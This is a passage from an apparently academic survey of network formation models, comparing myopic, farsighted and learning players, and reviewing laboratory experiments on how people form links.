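Players with true beliefs can still end up in a bad network, because each belief concerns only one link at a time. In another of Gilles's examples, a network with a single link gives the three players payoffs of 1, 1 and 2, while the complete network gives them 4, 2 and 4. Adding just one of the missing links would make all three worse off, so no player expects another to agree to it, and the single-link network is monadically stable. Gilles's approach is also static and does not describe how players' beliefs would come to be true.

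### Learning from one's own payoffs

Players with still less information may know only what they earned in the past. Chasparis and Shamma (2008), in *Efficient Network Formation by Distributed Reinforcement*, study such players in a version of Bala and Goyal's model with one-way flow. Each player starts with a probability for every possible set of links, picks a set at random according to these probabilities, and observes the resulting payoff. If the payoff is positive, the player becomes more likely to pick the same set again.

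In period $t$, a payoff of $u$ raises the probability $p$ of the chosen set to

$$p + \frac{u}{t}(1-p),$$

and reduces all the other probabilities by the fraction $u/t$. Suppose that there are three players, each link costs 0.5, and each other player's information is worth 1. Player 1 has four options: no links, a link to 2, a link to 3, or both. If all four have a probability of 25 per cent in period 10 and player 1 picks the link to 2 and gets everyone's information, the payoff is 1.5. The probability of that option rises to 36 per cent, and each of the others falls to 21 per cent. Later payoffs have less effect because $t$ is larger, so habits become harder to change. Players also occasionally choose completely at random.

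These players do not need to see any links other than their own or know what anyone else earns. But in large groups they need a good memory, because the number of probabilities doubles with each additional player.

Best responders who break ties at random always leave a star for a wheel in this setting. Learners may stay in the star because, once they have formed a habit, they rarely try an equally good alternative. In two of Chasparis and Shamma's three-player simulations, one group ended in a wheel and the other in a star, both within 100 periods.

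If forming a new link costs more than keeping an old one, learners, like best responders, can settle on any Nash network. Nash networks include flowers, in which several circles share one player. For example, the circles 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and 1 → 4 → 5 → 1 share player 1 and form a five-player flower.

Chasparis and Shamma found that learners can avoid the star if they also follow trends, giving extra weight $\gamma$ to options they have recently become more likely to choose. An outer player in the three-player star has an equally good alternative, so any $\gamma$ above 2/3 is enough to destabilize the star. In a wheel, a player's best alternative is to add a second link, which would reduce the payoff from 1.5 to 1, so the wheel remains stable as long as $\gamma$ is below about 3/2. In a simulation with $\gamma = 1$, players who started close to the star moved to the wheel within about 500 periods.

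With ten players and the same costs, $\gamma$ would have to be between about 0.12 and 0.19. An engineer who knows the network's size and the cost of a link could program sensors with a suitable value, but it is less clear why people would have one.

### Friendships with limited time and information

In *Friends with Costs and Benefits* (Balepur, Lee and Sundaram, 2023), each person sees only part of the network and can have at most $\kappa$ friends. There are two types of people. People differ in whether they want friends of their own type or the other type, and in whether they want friends who know each other or friends who don't. A person's payoff is the sum of two scores, each between 0 and 1, that measure how well their friends match these two preferences.

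Everyone starts without friends, and each period has two stages:

1. Each person considers their friends' friends and one randomly chosen stranger. Anyone with fewer than $\kappa$ friends proposes to the candidate who would raise their payoff the most, if there is one.
2. Each person accepts one proposal, ends one friendship or does nothing, whichever gives them the highest payoff. Those who have made a proposal assume that the other person will accept it, and cannot accept another if they have room for only one more friend.

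Everyone acts at the same time. Balepur and colleagues argue that the process settles because the number of stable trios, in which all three people are as satisfied with each other as possible, never falls. If so, that number must eventually stop changing, but this does not prove that the network does, because friendships outside these trios could keep forming and ending.

One study simulated groups of 150, anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many people can maintain an active community, with up to ten friends each. It ran each of 81 combinations of preferences ten times. Groups split into more tightly knit communities when more people wanted their friends to know each other and to be of their own type. Stable communities did not form when most people wanted friends who knew each other but were of the other type. These wishes conflict because there are only two types, so at least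 two of any three mutual friends must be of the same type.

Balepur and colleagues then fitted the model to social networks among households in 75 Indian villages, with wealth as the type. They measured the misfit by comparing the model's networks with the real ones on how often a household's friends knew each other and how often friends had similar wealth, with 0 for a perfect fit. The misfit averaged 0.110 over all the villages. A model by Christakis and colleagues, in which people consider one randomly chosen link at a time and have no limit on friends, averaged 0.139 over the 30 villages for which they could fit it.

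For two small villages, they also tested what happened when they removed one of the limits:

| Version of the model | Misfit, village 6 | Misfit, village 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| Can propose to anyone | 0.084 | 0.186 |
| No limit on friends | 0.177 | 0.264 |

Both limits improved the fit, and the limit on friends mattered more, because without it the simulated networks had far too many links. But two villages are not much evidence. The model also did poorly in villages where many friends knew each other. In the five villages with the worst fit, the model matched best when it assumed that everyone wanted their friends to know each other, but the misfit was still between 0.18 and 0.25.

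## Looking more than one step ahead

The players so far differ in how much of the network they see, but nearly all of them judge a change by what it pays right away. This can be costly even for four players who see everything. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, researchers work in pairs and divide their time equally among their projects, so anyone who takes on a new co-author has less time for the old ones. Player $i$ earns

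$$u_i(g) = \sum_{j} \left(\frac{1}{d_i} + \frac{1}{d_j} + \frac{1}{d_i d_j}\right),$$

where the sum runs over $i$'s co-authors and $d_i$ is the number of co-authors $i$ has. The first two terms are the time that each of them puts into the project, and the third is an extra benefit from working together. A player without co-authors earns nothing.

Suppose players 1 and 2 work together, and so do 3 and 4. Each earns 3, and the total of 12 is the highest possible. The table shows what happens when myopic players then meet and link.

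| Link added | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 13 | 3.25 (+0.25) | 2 (−1) | 3.25 (+0.25) | 2 (−1) | 10.5 |
| 24 | 2.5 (−0.75) | 2.5 (+0.5) | 2.5 (−0.75) | 2.5 (+0.5) | 10 |
| 14 | 2.78 (+0.28) | 2 (−0.5) | 2 (−0.5) | 2.78 (+0.28) | 9.56 |
| 23 | 2.33 (−0.44) | 2.33 (+0.33) | 2.33 (+0.33) | 2.33 (−0.44) | 9.33 |

With four players, each new link raises the payoffs of the two who form it but lowers the payoffs of the other two by more. Nobody ever gains by cutting a link, so myopic players end up in the complete network whatever order they meet in. All four then earn less than they did at the start.

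### The way back

Players 3 and 4 could restore the two pairs if they were willing to accept a temporary loss. They would drop all their links, including the one between them, and then link to each other again.

| Change | Player 3 earns | Player 4 earns |
|---|---|---|
| complete network | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 cuts the link to 1 | 2 | 2.78 |
| 3 cuts the link to 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 3 cuts the link to 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
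| 4 cuts the link to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 cuts the link to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 link | 3 | 3 |

Every cut lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, so a myopic player would make none of them. But whoever moves is earning less than 3 at the time and expects to earn 3 at the end.

The last step back to the pairs has to be a new link, which is why 3 and 4 cut the link between them and then form it again. If they kept it and cut only their links to 1 and 2, a single link between the two pairs would at some point remain. The players at its ends would then be in the middle of a line of four, earning 3.25 each, and neither would cut it.

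Such a sequence is called a farsighted improving path. Like an improving path, it changes one link at a time, but the players who make each change compare the current network with the final network on the path rather than the next one. A player can cut a link if they strictly prefer the final network. Two players can add a link if one strictly prefers the final network and the other likes it at least as much as the current one.

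### Farsightedly stable sets

We might call a network stable for farsighted players if no farsighted improving path leads away from it. No four-player network in the co-author model is stable in this sense. The network of two separate pairs is not, because players 1 and 3 would both rather be in the middle of a line, and they can get there by linking to each other. From every other network, some farsighted improving path leads to the two pairs.

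Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2009), in *Farsightedly stable networks*, therefore defined stability for sets of networks. A set is pairwise farsightedly stable if it meets three conditions:

- Any change of one link that leads out of the set may be followed by a farsighted improving path back into it, to a network in which the change has not paid off. For a new link, this means that one of the two players is worse off than before or that both are equally well off. For a cut, it means that the player who made it is no better off.
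- From every network outside the set, a farsighted improving path leads into it.
- No smaller set inside it meets the first two conditions.

The three ways of dividing four researchers into pairs form such a set. If players 1 and 3 link, player 4 can drop the link to player 3, player 3 can drop the link to player 1, and 3 and 4 can link again. Player 4 was earning 2 at the end of the line, and player 3 earns 2 once player 4 has left, so both prefer the pairs. Players 1 and 3 gain nothing from linking, because they end up with 3 each, as before. All three pairings have to be in the set, because everyone earns 3 in each and nobody would start a move from one to another.

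Herings and colleagues proved that at least one such set always exists. If one network gives every player a higher payoff than any other network does, it is the only prediction.

Foresight can also lead players to form their first links. In the connections model with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, five myopic players with no links never form any, though each would earn 0.4 in a circle. *Non-Myopic Formation of Circle Networks* (Watts, 2002) showed that players who look ahead can form circles in this model. Suppose players 1 to 5 link one after another in a line and then close the circle. The first two lose 0.05 each, and player 2 then drops to $-0.1$ by linking to player 3. But every player earns less than 0.4 just before adding a link, including the two ends of the finished line, who earn 0.3875. The sequence is therefore a farsighted improving path, because everyone who adds a link prefers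 the final circle to their current position.

### How far ahead is far enough

In *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness* (2019), Herings and colleagues treat myopia and full foresight as the two ends of a scale. Players foresee at most $K$ changes, counting their own. Suppose a player considers a change that leads out of a stable set of networks. If the others' reactions would end before the horizon, the player can judge whether the resulting network would last, so only a network in the set can deter the change. If the reactions take up the whole horizon, the player treats the last network they can foresee as the outcome.

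The second condition changes as well. From any network outside the set, players must be able to reach the set by following one or more farsighted improving paths of at most $K$ steps each, with each path starting where the last one ended. They may therefore end up in a network that none of them foresaw when they began.

At $K = 1$ there is exactly one stable set, made up of all pairwise stable networks and all networks in closed cycles. If no player is ever indifferent about a link, this set contains a stable set for every longer horizon. In that case, however far ahead the players look, at least one stable set consists only of networks where myopic players could also end up.

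In the co-author example, a horizon of two is enough to keep the pairs together. Players 1 and 3 can see that if they link, 2 and 4 will gain by linking too, which leaves everyone with 2.5. But a horizon of two does not lead players out of the complete network, because no sequence of two changes would benefit everyone who had to make them, and the route in the table takes six. *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) simulated the co-author model with players of limited foresight and found that they avoid the conflict between stability and efficiency only if the network is small enough.

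The number of steps players need to look ahead can grow quickly with the size of the group. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014) describe an investment game in a working-paper version of *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness*. A link costs each of the two players it joins 1 and brings nothing until every pair has linked. Everyone then receives $n$, for a profit of 1 each. Myopic players who start with no links never form one. Farsighted players do, but only if they can foresee all $n(n-1)/2$ links, which is 3 for three players, 6 for four and 45 for ten. If they can foresee only one link fewer, the empty network is as stable as it is for myopic players.

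Other payoffs require less foresight. In a model of criminal networks, the best-connected members of a gang share the loot, and a bigger gang has a better chance of getting it. In one example with three criminals, two are linked and earn 2 each, while the outsider earns 1. If the outsider links to one of them, that one earns 9 and the other two earn nothing, so a myopic outsider refuses. An outsider who sees two moves ahead accepts, because the two who have nothing will then link and all three will earn 3. Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch report in *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks* that a horizon of $n - 1$ is enough to make the complete network the only prediction, which for ten criminals means nine moves instead of 45.

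In research alliances between firms, how far ahead the firms look may not matter. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2023), in *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation*, found that each pairwise stable network, in which firms split into two groups of nearly equal size, remains stable whenever firms look two or more steps ahead.

### A longer horizon can hurt

A three-player example from the working paper shows that looking further ahead does not always help. The group as a whole does best when only players 1 and 2 are linked.

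| Network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no links | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| {12} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {23} | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {12, 23} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The other four networks give no player a payoff above 3. If player 1 is myopic, they cut the link to player 2 to get 5. Players 2 and 3 then link, and player 1's payoff falls to 1. The only pairwise stable network is {23}.

With a horizon of two, player 1 foresees the link between 2 and 3 and keeps the link to player 2. The network {12} is then stable on its own.

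This no longer holds with a horizon of three. Player 1 can now foresee that {23} would not last if {12} were the only stable network. The threat that held player 1 back is therefore no longer credible, but player 1 cannot yet see what would replace {23}.

With a horizon of four or more, player 1 can foresee the whole sequence. After 2 and 3 link, 1 and 2 would link again, and either 2 or 3 would then cut the link between them. Player 1 would return to a payoff of 4, having gained nothing, so {12} is stable again.

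{23} on its own is also a stable set at every horizon, so even players with unlimited foresight may end up in a network that gives all three a lower payoff than {12}.

### When only some players look ahead

Real groups probably contain both myopic and farsighted players. Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2020) model such groups in *Network formation with myopic and farsighted players*. At each step along a path of networks, a myopic player compares the current network with the next one, while a farsighted player compares it with the final one. A set of networks is stable if no such path leads from one member to another and every network outside the set has a path leading into it.

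A single farsighted player can turn the circle of four into the efficient star. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, each player in the circle 1–2–3–4 earns 0.65, while the centre of a star earns 0.6 and its outer players earn 0.7. Suppose only player 3 is farsighted. Player 3 cuts its links to 2 and 4, which reduces its own payoff to zero and leaves those two linked to player 1. The myopic players don't want to change the links among themselves, so player 3 can wait until it meets player 1, turning down 2 and 4 if it meets them first. Player 1 accepts the new link because it gains 0.2 immediately, and becomes the centre of a star.

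In larger groups, farsighted players may need to win over myopic ones who already have links. Luo and colleagues' proof has them first build a star among themselves, with one of them, say Ann, at its centre. Ann then offers links to myopic players. Suppose Bob is linked to somebody who has just linked to Ann. If there are $f$ farsighted players, a direct link to Ann brings Bob one step closer to all of them, and he accepts if

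$$c < \delta - \delta^2 + (f-1)(\delta^2 - \delta^3).$$

Bob now reaches his old partner through Ann, so he drops the link to them. In this way the whole group gathers around Ann. She then cuts all her links, because she would rather be an outer player, and a new star forms around a myopic player.

When $c$ is between $\delta - \delta^2$ and $\delta$, Luo and colleagues proved that stars with a myopic centre are the only stable outcome if at least one player is myopic and at least $1 + 1/(1-\delta)$ are farsighted. This means at least 3 farsighted players at $\delta = 0.5$ and 11 at $\delta = 0.9$. Two farsighted players are enough if $c$ is below $\delta - \delta^3$. The number required does not depend on the size of the group.

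That is a strong result, but it shows only that a suitable path exists. After Ann cuts her links, a star still forms only if the myopic players meet in the right order, which for ten of them had a chance of about one in 3.4 million. Farsighted players can refuse the wrong partners and start again after a failed attempt, but they cannot stop two myopic players from linking to each other.

The problem returns when everyone is farsighted, because nobody wants to be the centre. Each star is still a stable set on its own, but with four players and $c < \delta - \delta^3$, the three possible circles also form a stable set. The player at the centre of a star would cut a link if that led to a circle, where that player would earn slightly more. The other players therefore benefit from having a myopic player at the centre. If that player became farsighted, the star would break up and another would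 form around one of the remaining myopic players.

### Numbers, positions and segregation

In other models, the outcome depends on whether the number of farsighted players reaches a threshold. Suppose a link is worth having only if the partner has at least four links, counting the new one, and is worth more the more links the partner has. No myopic player would add the first link to an empty network. Four farsighted players can link among themselves, which gives each of them three links, and a myopic player then gains by linking to any of them. Eventually everyone links to everyone else. Three farsighted players are too few to start this process, so the empty network remains stable.

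Where the farsighted players are in the network can matter as much as how many there are. Luo and colleagues give an example in which four players earn 8 each with no links and 9 each in the complete network. In a line of four, the two middle players earn 8 and the two end players earn 5. A middle player who cuts the link to the nearer end becomes the end of a line of three and earns 9. The new middle player then earns $-2$ and cuts a link too, and soon no links are left. A myopic middle player makes the first cut for the immediate gain, but a farsighted one keeps the link because they foresee ending up with 8 again. The line is therefore stable if the middle players are farsighted and the end players are myopic, but not if all four are myopic or all four are farsighted.

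In a close relative of the co-author model, myopic and farsighted players form separate groups. A link to someone with $d$ links is worth $(1/2)^d$, and links cost almost nothing. The efficient networks are again pairs, in which each player earns about 0.5. In one stable outcome with six myopic and four farsighted players, the farsighted players form two pairs and refuse all other links, while the myopic players all link to each other and earn about 0.16 each. If all ten players were myopic, they would all link together and earn less than 0.02 each. The myopic players therefore benefit from the others' foresight, although they earn much less than the farsighted players.

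Foresight does not always help those who have it. Luo and colleagues note that in research alliances, a myopic firm may earn more than a farsighted one. The approach began with marriage markets, where Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2017) found in *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players* that the side that looks ahead can do better. If all the women are farsighted, the stable matching they like best is a stable set on its own.

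### When the way there costs something

In all these definitions, a farsighted player cares only about the last network. Player 3 in the circle of four gave up 0.65 a period to earn 0.7 later. If one of the six pairs meets each period, player 3 spends six periods on average without links and loses about 3.9. Player 3 then gains 0.05 a period over the original payoff, so it needs 78 periods to make up the loss.

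Dutta, Ghosal and Ray (2003) include such costs in *Farsighted Network Formation*. In each period, one randomly chosen pair of players is active. The two can link to each other, and each can cut any of their own links. Everyone then receives their payoff from the resulting network. A payoff in the next period counts $\beta$ times as much as one today, so $\beta$ near zero means myopia and $\beta$ near one means patience. Players' choices depend only on the current network and on which pair is active. In equilibrium, no active player gains by cutting different links, and no active pair can both gain by changing their decision about the link between them.

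The main example has three players. With one link, the two linked players earn 1 each and the third earns nothing. With two links, everyone earns nothing. In the complete network everyone earns 1, so it is the efficient network, with a total payoff of 3 compared with 2 for the one-link network.

Suppose players 1 and 2 are linked. To reach the complete network, they must pass through a network with two links, where they would earn nothing for three periods on average before earning 1 again. They therefore gain nothing from helping player 3, however patient they are. Player 1 might still go along out of fear that player 2 will otherwise leave to join player 3. Dutta and colleagues proved that such fears cannot sustain each other here. If players are patient, no equilibrium without randomised choices leads to the complete network from every starting point.

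Foresight does not help the co-authors either. Dutta and colleagues showed that if every new link raises the immediate payoffs of both players it connects, there is an equilibrium in which everyone always links and the complete network forms, however patient the players are. The four-player co-author model meets this condition. If everyone expects the others to link whenever they can, a player who refuses a link only loses the gain from it, so all four link and end up with a payoff of 2.33 each.

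### Waiting for others to start

A farsighted player may prefer to let somebody else go first when the first few links bring losses, even if later links more than make up for them. Dutta and colleagues give an example in which two linked players earn $-2$ each, three players joined by two links earn $-1$ each, and everyone earns 1 in the complete network. A player without links earns nothing. Suppose that players 1 and 2 always agree to link, and that $\beta = 0.9$. If player 3 is active and agrees to form the first link, their expected discounted payoff is about 1.4. If they wait for players 1 and 2 to link and join afterwards, it is about 3.2.

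If everyone reasoned this way, no link would form. Dutta and colleagues proved that this need not happen when players are sufficiently patient and each link makes further links more worthwhile. A pair one link short of a profitable network will form that link because they will soon earn a permanent profit. A pair two links short can count on this, so they will form a link too, and the same reasoning extends back to the empty network.

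But this is only one of the possible equilibria. In another of their examples, four players earn 1 each in the complete network, while two players who are linked only to each other lose 50 each. In one equilibrium, every active player cuts all their links. A player in the complete network who expects the others to leave will leave too, to avoid being in the last linked pair. Looking ahead here destroys an efficient network that myopic players would have kept, because each of them would lose 1 by cutting all their links.

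### Punishing those who refuse

In Dutta and colleagues' model, players' choices depend only on the current network. Refusing a link leaves the network unchanged, so players cannot punish a refusal. Song and van der Schaar added a public signal that indicates whether to cooperate or punish. While cooperating, players form exactly the links in a network they have agreed on. If someone refuses one of those links, or two players form any other link, everyone cuts all their links for a fixed number of periods and then starts again.

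A player cannot escape the punishment, because a link needs the consent of both players and all the others refuse. Song and van der Schaar proved that if a network gives every player a positive payoff, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium that reaches that network from any starting point and stays there. They assume that a player without links earns nothing and that payoffs depend only on the part of the network to which a player is connected.

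In Dutta and colleagues' three-player example, players 1 and 2 now have a reason to let player 3 in. If they do, they go without a payoff for about three periods. If refusing would mean going without one for ten periods, they will agree, and the efficient network forms.

No punishment can keep players in a network that gives them a negative payoff, because they can always leave. At $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, the centre of the five-player star gets $-0.2$, so the star cannot last, however patient the players are. At $c = 0.3$, the centre gets $0.8$ and the star can last.

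The problem with this theorem is that it allows so many outcomes. In the four-player co-author model, anyone with at least one link earns a positive amount, and everyone has a link in 41 of the 64 possible networks. Patient players can sustain any of these 41, from the efficient pairs to the complete network, whereas myopic players always end up in the same network.

### What each side gets right

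Song and van der Schaar argue that myopic models leave out an important part of how people weigh a link, and that this is why such models often predict that efficient networks will not form. The co-author example supports the first point. Players 1 and 3 gain 0.25 each by linking and lose three times as much at the next step. Researchers who know each other well would almost certainly foresee that loss, and they would need to look only one move further to do so.

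The case against assuming foresight is strongest when players need a lot of it. Herings and colleagues say that their own concept requires too much of players in large groups. Ten players in the investment game would have to foresee 45 links, each of which loses money until the last one forms. Luo and colleagues' farsighted players must also know exactly who else is farsighted, which people can hardly observe.

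Another objection, from Dekel (2023) in *Essays on Network Formation and Farsighted Behavior*, is that players on a farsighted improving path compare the last network with the present one, when they should compare it with what would happen if they did not move. The first two players in the circle of five accept a loss because 0.4 is better than zero. But if another pair would have started the circle anyway, they would have done better to wait. The players in Dutta and colleagues' model do make this comparison, which is why some of them choose not to move.

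A related weakness is optimism, because a network counts as reachable if one suitable path leads to it, even if a player along the way would prefer a different path. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a result by Ray and Vohra that many farsighted stable sets also satisfy stricter requirements.

Whether assuming foresight leads to too many predicted networks depends on how closely the players' interests agree. Luo and colleagues proved that when every network gives all players the same payoff, myopic players may stop at any pairwise stable network, while farsighted players always reach an efficient one. The more players look ahead, the fewer inefficient networks remain. When interests conflict, assuming foresight can add predictions instead. In the model similar to the co-author model, with four farsighted players and somewhat higher link costs, the efficient pairs form one stable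 set. Lines of four form others, in which the two middle players gain at the expense of the players at the ends.

A short horizon avoids much of the calculation and still prevents mistakes like the one players 1 and 3 made. It also seems closer to how people behave, since the experiments that Luo and colleagues cite classify most subjects as myopic and many of the rest as looking only a little further ahead.

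## Laboratory evidence on how people form links

In a laboratory experiment on network formation, subjects earn money according to the network they build. The experimenter sets the payoffs for every possible network and observes which links they form. We can therefore compare each choice with what a myopic or a farsighted player would have done.

The results seem to conflict. In 2011, one team classified only 8 per cent of its subjects as myopic, but two of its members later described most subjects in the published study as myopic. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what subjects earned money for and how researchers classified their choices.

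### Six people and one-way links

Callander and Plott ran twelve sessions at the California Institute of Technology, each with six students. Links worked as in Bala and Goyal's one-way flow model. Subjects could see one another's links but could not talk, and each round began with no links.

In the second series of sessions, each piece of information was initially worth 25 cents and a link cost 15. A subject in a wheel earned \$1.35 a round, compared with 75 cents for someone who linked directly to all five others and 25 cents for someone with no links and only their own information.

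| | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5 | 7 |
| How subjects chose links | all at once, on paper | at any time during a two-minute round, by computer |
| Fee for changing a link | none | 5 cents |
| Rounds | 10 to 20, usually with a random end | 15 to 20, with a random end |
| Sessions that settled | 2 | 6 |

A group counted as settled if it formed the same network in three consecutive rounds. All eight groups that settled formed a Nash network, although more than a billion networks were possible. At least one of these Nash networks was not strict, since two subjects could have done equally well with a different link.

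Six of the eight groups settled on a wheel that followed the subjects' identification numbers, which matched the order of their seats. Best responses alone would not explain this. Only two of the 120 possible wheels with six players follow the numbers, one in each direction. Players in Bala and Goyal's model ignore the numbers, so if they started without links, they would reach one of these two wheels only one time in sixty. The subjects apparently used the numbers to coordinate, but they were not tied to them. When Callander and Plott raised the cost of links between neighbours in three sessions that had settled, each group moved to a different wheel.

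The four groups that never settled may have run out of time, since Bala and Goyal's simulated players sometimes needed dozens of periods. But some groups formed a wheel and then left it, which a best responder would never do. In one of these groups, a subject always waited until the last few seconds of the round to choose. Callander and Plott suggest that this may have led another subject to abandon the wheel.

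More groups settled in the second series, where subjects could see and react to each other's changes within a round. This fits Bala and Goyal's finding that players who all move at once can keep responding to links that no longer exist. But the second series also added a fee for changing links, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

### Giving up profit to guide others

Callander and Plott compared two rules that the 30 subjects in the first series might have followed. One was to best-respond to the current links. The other was to link only to the subject who would come next in a wheel arranged in numerical order, whatever anyone else did.

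The second rule can cost money in the short run. Suppose six subjects are one link short of a wheel. The links are 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 and 5 → 6 → 1, and subject 4 has not formed any. With the payoffs above, subject 1 earns 85 cents. Adding a second link, to subject 5, would raise this to \$1.20, so it is a best response.

But the second link would also let subject 4 get everyone's information by linking to any one of 1, 5 or 6. A link to 1 would create a flower, a Nash network in which subject 1 has to keep paying for two links. If subject 1 keeps only one link, subject 4's only best response is to link to 5, which completes the wheel. Subject 1 would then have given up 35 cents in one round to earn 15 cents more in each later round.

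Callander and Plott calculated how likely each subject's choices would be under best response and under the numerical rule, allowing for errors. No subject followed best response in every round, even allowing for rounds in which they kept their old links. For all subjects together, Callander and Plott could reject best response even with an error rate of 50 per cent. The numerical rule fitted 17 subjects better and best response fitted 12 better, with one tie. Five subjects played their part in a numerical wheel in every round, although two of them were in groups that never formed a wheel.

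In every group, most subjects seemed to follow the numerical rule from early on. The groups that settled were those where the remaining one or two subjects joined in. These subjects may have understood what the others were trying to show them, or they may have just best-responded. In the example, subject 4 completes the wheel either way.

The evidence that persistence by some subjects caused groups to settle is weaker. Callander and Plott report a significant relationship between how often subjects followed the rule and whether their group settled. But the regression uses only four sessions and has a p-value of 0.14, which does not usually count as significant.

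Some behaviour looked like best response at the group level. The total number of links tended to rise after rounds in which some subjects lacked information, and to fall after rounds in which everyone had all the information. Bala and Goyal's model therefore predicted fairly well where groups would settle, but did not describe how most individuals chose their links.

### When the stable network is unequal

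A wheel gives everyone the same payoff, which may have made it easier for subjects to accept. In *It's All About Connections*, Falk and Kosfeld (2003) tested Bala and Goyal's model with one-way and two-way flow. Nash and strict Nash networks predicted behaviour well with one-way flow but largely failed to with two-way flow. Subjects also learned much more with one-way flow. Higher link costs made Nash networks more common with one-way flow but less common with two-way flow.

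Falk and Kosfeld found that unequal payoffs had an important effect on how people formed links. With two-way flow, Bala and Goyal's model predicts a star whose centre pays for every link. A selfish best responder at the centre would keep all the links because dropping one would lower their payoff. Someone who resents paying for everyone else might drop the links anyway, or wait for another person to take over.

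Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2011) report in *Myopic or farsighted?* that Goeree, Riedl and Ule also found little support for strict Nash predictions when players were alike but the predicted network gave them different positions. This is a problem for myopic models that predict stars, because identical players have no obvious way to decide who should be the centre, even if they would all keep their links once a star had formed.

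### Linking to the most connected person

In Watts's model, myopic players rarely form a star in large groups, but laboratory subjects seem to do better. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that subjects formed networks with few links and short distances, and that these networks were highly efficient in both small and large groups.

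Choi and colleagues explain their data with a model that combines myopic best response with a simple rule of linking to one of the most connected people. This rule requires much less calculation than comparing every possible set of links. It also solves part of the coordination problem, because anyone who happens to gain a few extra links becomes the obvious partner for everyone else.

In Watts's model, for example, a newcomer to a line of three who links to the most connected player would choose the middle one, who also offers the highest immediate payoff. A choice that looks like a careful best response may therefore come from a habit of choosing popular partners. The two would be easier to tell apart if the most connected player did not offer the highest immediate payoff.

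### When both people must agree

In *Are Individuals Profit Maximising in Network Formation?*, Di Cagno and Sciubba (2005) had subjects propose links simultaneously, and a link formed only if both people proposed it. Subjects benefited from every connection, direct or indirect, but paid only for direct links. The game had several equilibria, which made it hard for groups to converge to the stable network. The same difficulty had led Jackson and Wolinsky to replace Nash equilibrium with pairwise stability.

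In *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh (2021) let groups of six change their network over time. Links needed mutual consent. They tested several sets of payoffs and compared the results with pairwise Nash stable networks, in which nobody gains by cutting any number of their links and no unlinked pair would agree to form a link.

When a stable network existed, groups tended to reach it. When none existed, they kept moving within the closed cycle. The second result is particularly good evidence for improving paths, because the theory predicted which networks subjects would keep returning to even though none was stable.

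Carrillo and Gaduh also found that most individual decisions were myopically rational, though with systematic exceptions that could matter even if they were rare. When there were two stable networks and one was better for everyone, groups often reached the better one. If all errors were equally likely, they would not favour a network for its higher payoffs, as the example with payoffs of 10 and 6 showed. Subjects may have passed up an immediate gain when they could see a better network, or immediate gains may have led them to it anyway.

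The way payoffs are presented can also affect subjects' behavior. Kirchsteiger and colleagues describe an experiment by Pantz and Ziegelmeyer in which three firms formed research alliances and then competed in a market. The results generally supported pairwise stability, but subjects behaved very differently when they received the profits that theory predicted for each network than when they also had to choose how much to produce. When subjects choose production, an unexpected link may reflect a different forecast of the market rather than a different way of choosing links. The pairwise stable networks were also stable for farsighted players, so the experiment could not show how far ahead subjects looked.

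### Four people and a costly first link

Kirchsteiger and colleagues designed their 2011 experiment to separate myopia from foresight. They recruited 144 students at the University of Milan-Bicocca and divided them into 36 groups of four. Each group played the game three times, starting without links each time.

At each stage, the computer picked a pair at random, but never the same pair twice in a row. If the two were not linked, they could form a link by mutual agreement, and if they were linked, either could cut it. Everyone saw the current network and payoffs, and knew from the start what every possible network would pay. The game ended when all four said they were satisfied. From stage 26, it also had a 20 per cent chance of ending at each stage.

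The payoffs made it costly to begin. The table shows one route from no links to the complete network.

| Network | Points for each player |
|---|---|
| no links | 20 each |
| one link | 2 for the linked players, 26 for the others |
| two separate pairs | 10 each |
| line of four | 6 in the middle, 24 at the ends |
| circle | 18 each |
| all links but one | 34 for two players, 24 for the other two |
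| complete | 40 each |

Each of the first four links on this route lowers the payoffs of both players who form it, so myopic players would never leave the empty network. The last two links raise the payoffs of those who form them, and everyone ends up with twice as many points as at the start. Farsighted improving paths lead to the complete network from every other network, and none leads away from it.

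| Final network | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 28% | 14% | 19% |
| complete | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| any other | 30% | 16% | 11% |

In all but one of the 108 games, the group formed at least one link. Groups that had reached the complete network almost always did so again in the next game. In third games that ended by stage 25, before the random ending could interrupt play, 83 per cent of groups finished with the complete network and the rest with no links.

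Kirchsteiger and colleagues classified subjects by comparing each decision with two rules. Under the myopic rule, a subject accepted a link if it did not lower their immediate payoff and cut a link if doing so raised that payoff. Under the farsighted rule, a subject accepted every link at first but switched to the myopic rule at stage 20 if the group still had fewer than four links. The researchers set aside decisions that fitted both rules, then classified each subject by the rule that matched more than half of their remaining decisions.

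By this test, 74 per cent of subjects were farsighted and 8 per cent myopic. One per cent consistently followed neither rule, and the test could not classify the remaining 17 per cent. Groups that finished without links contained 1.3 myopic subjects on average, while those that formed the complete network contained almost none. One person who refuses every link is enough to prevent the complete network, even if the other three are farsighted.

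The results clearly reject the idea that subjects considered only the next payoff. But the experiment made it unusually easy to accept a temporary loss. Subjects earned money only for the final network in each game, at six points to the euro. Someone who dropped from 20 points to 2 lost no money unless the game ended there, and during the first 25 stages they could keep the game going by saying they were not satisfied.

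Subjects also had plenty of time to build the complete network. If all four accept every link, this takes about 12 stages on average. Subjects could therefore accept links for a while, see whether the others cooperated, and cut the links if they did not. Outside the laboratory, people usually suffer the effects of a bad network while waiting for a better one, as in Dutta, Ghosal and Ray's model.

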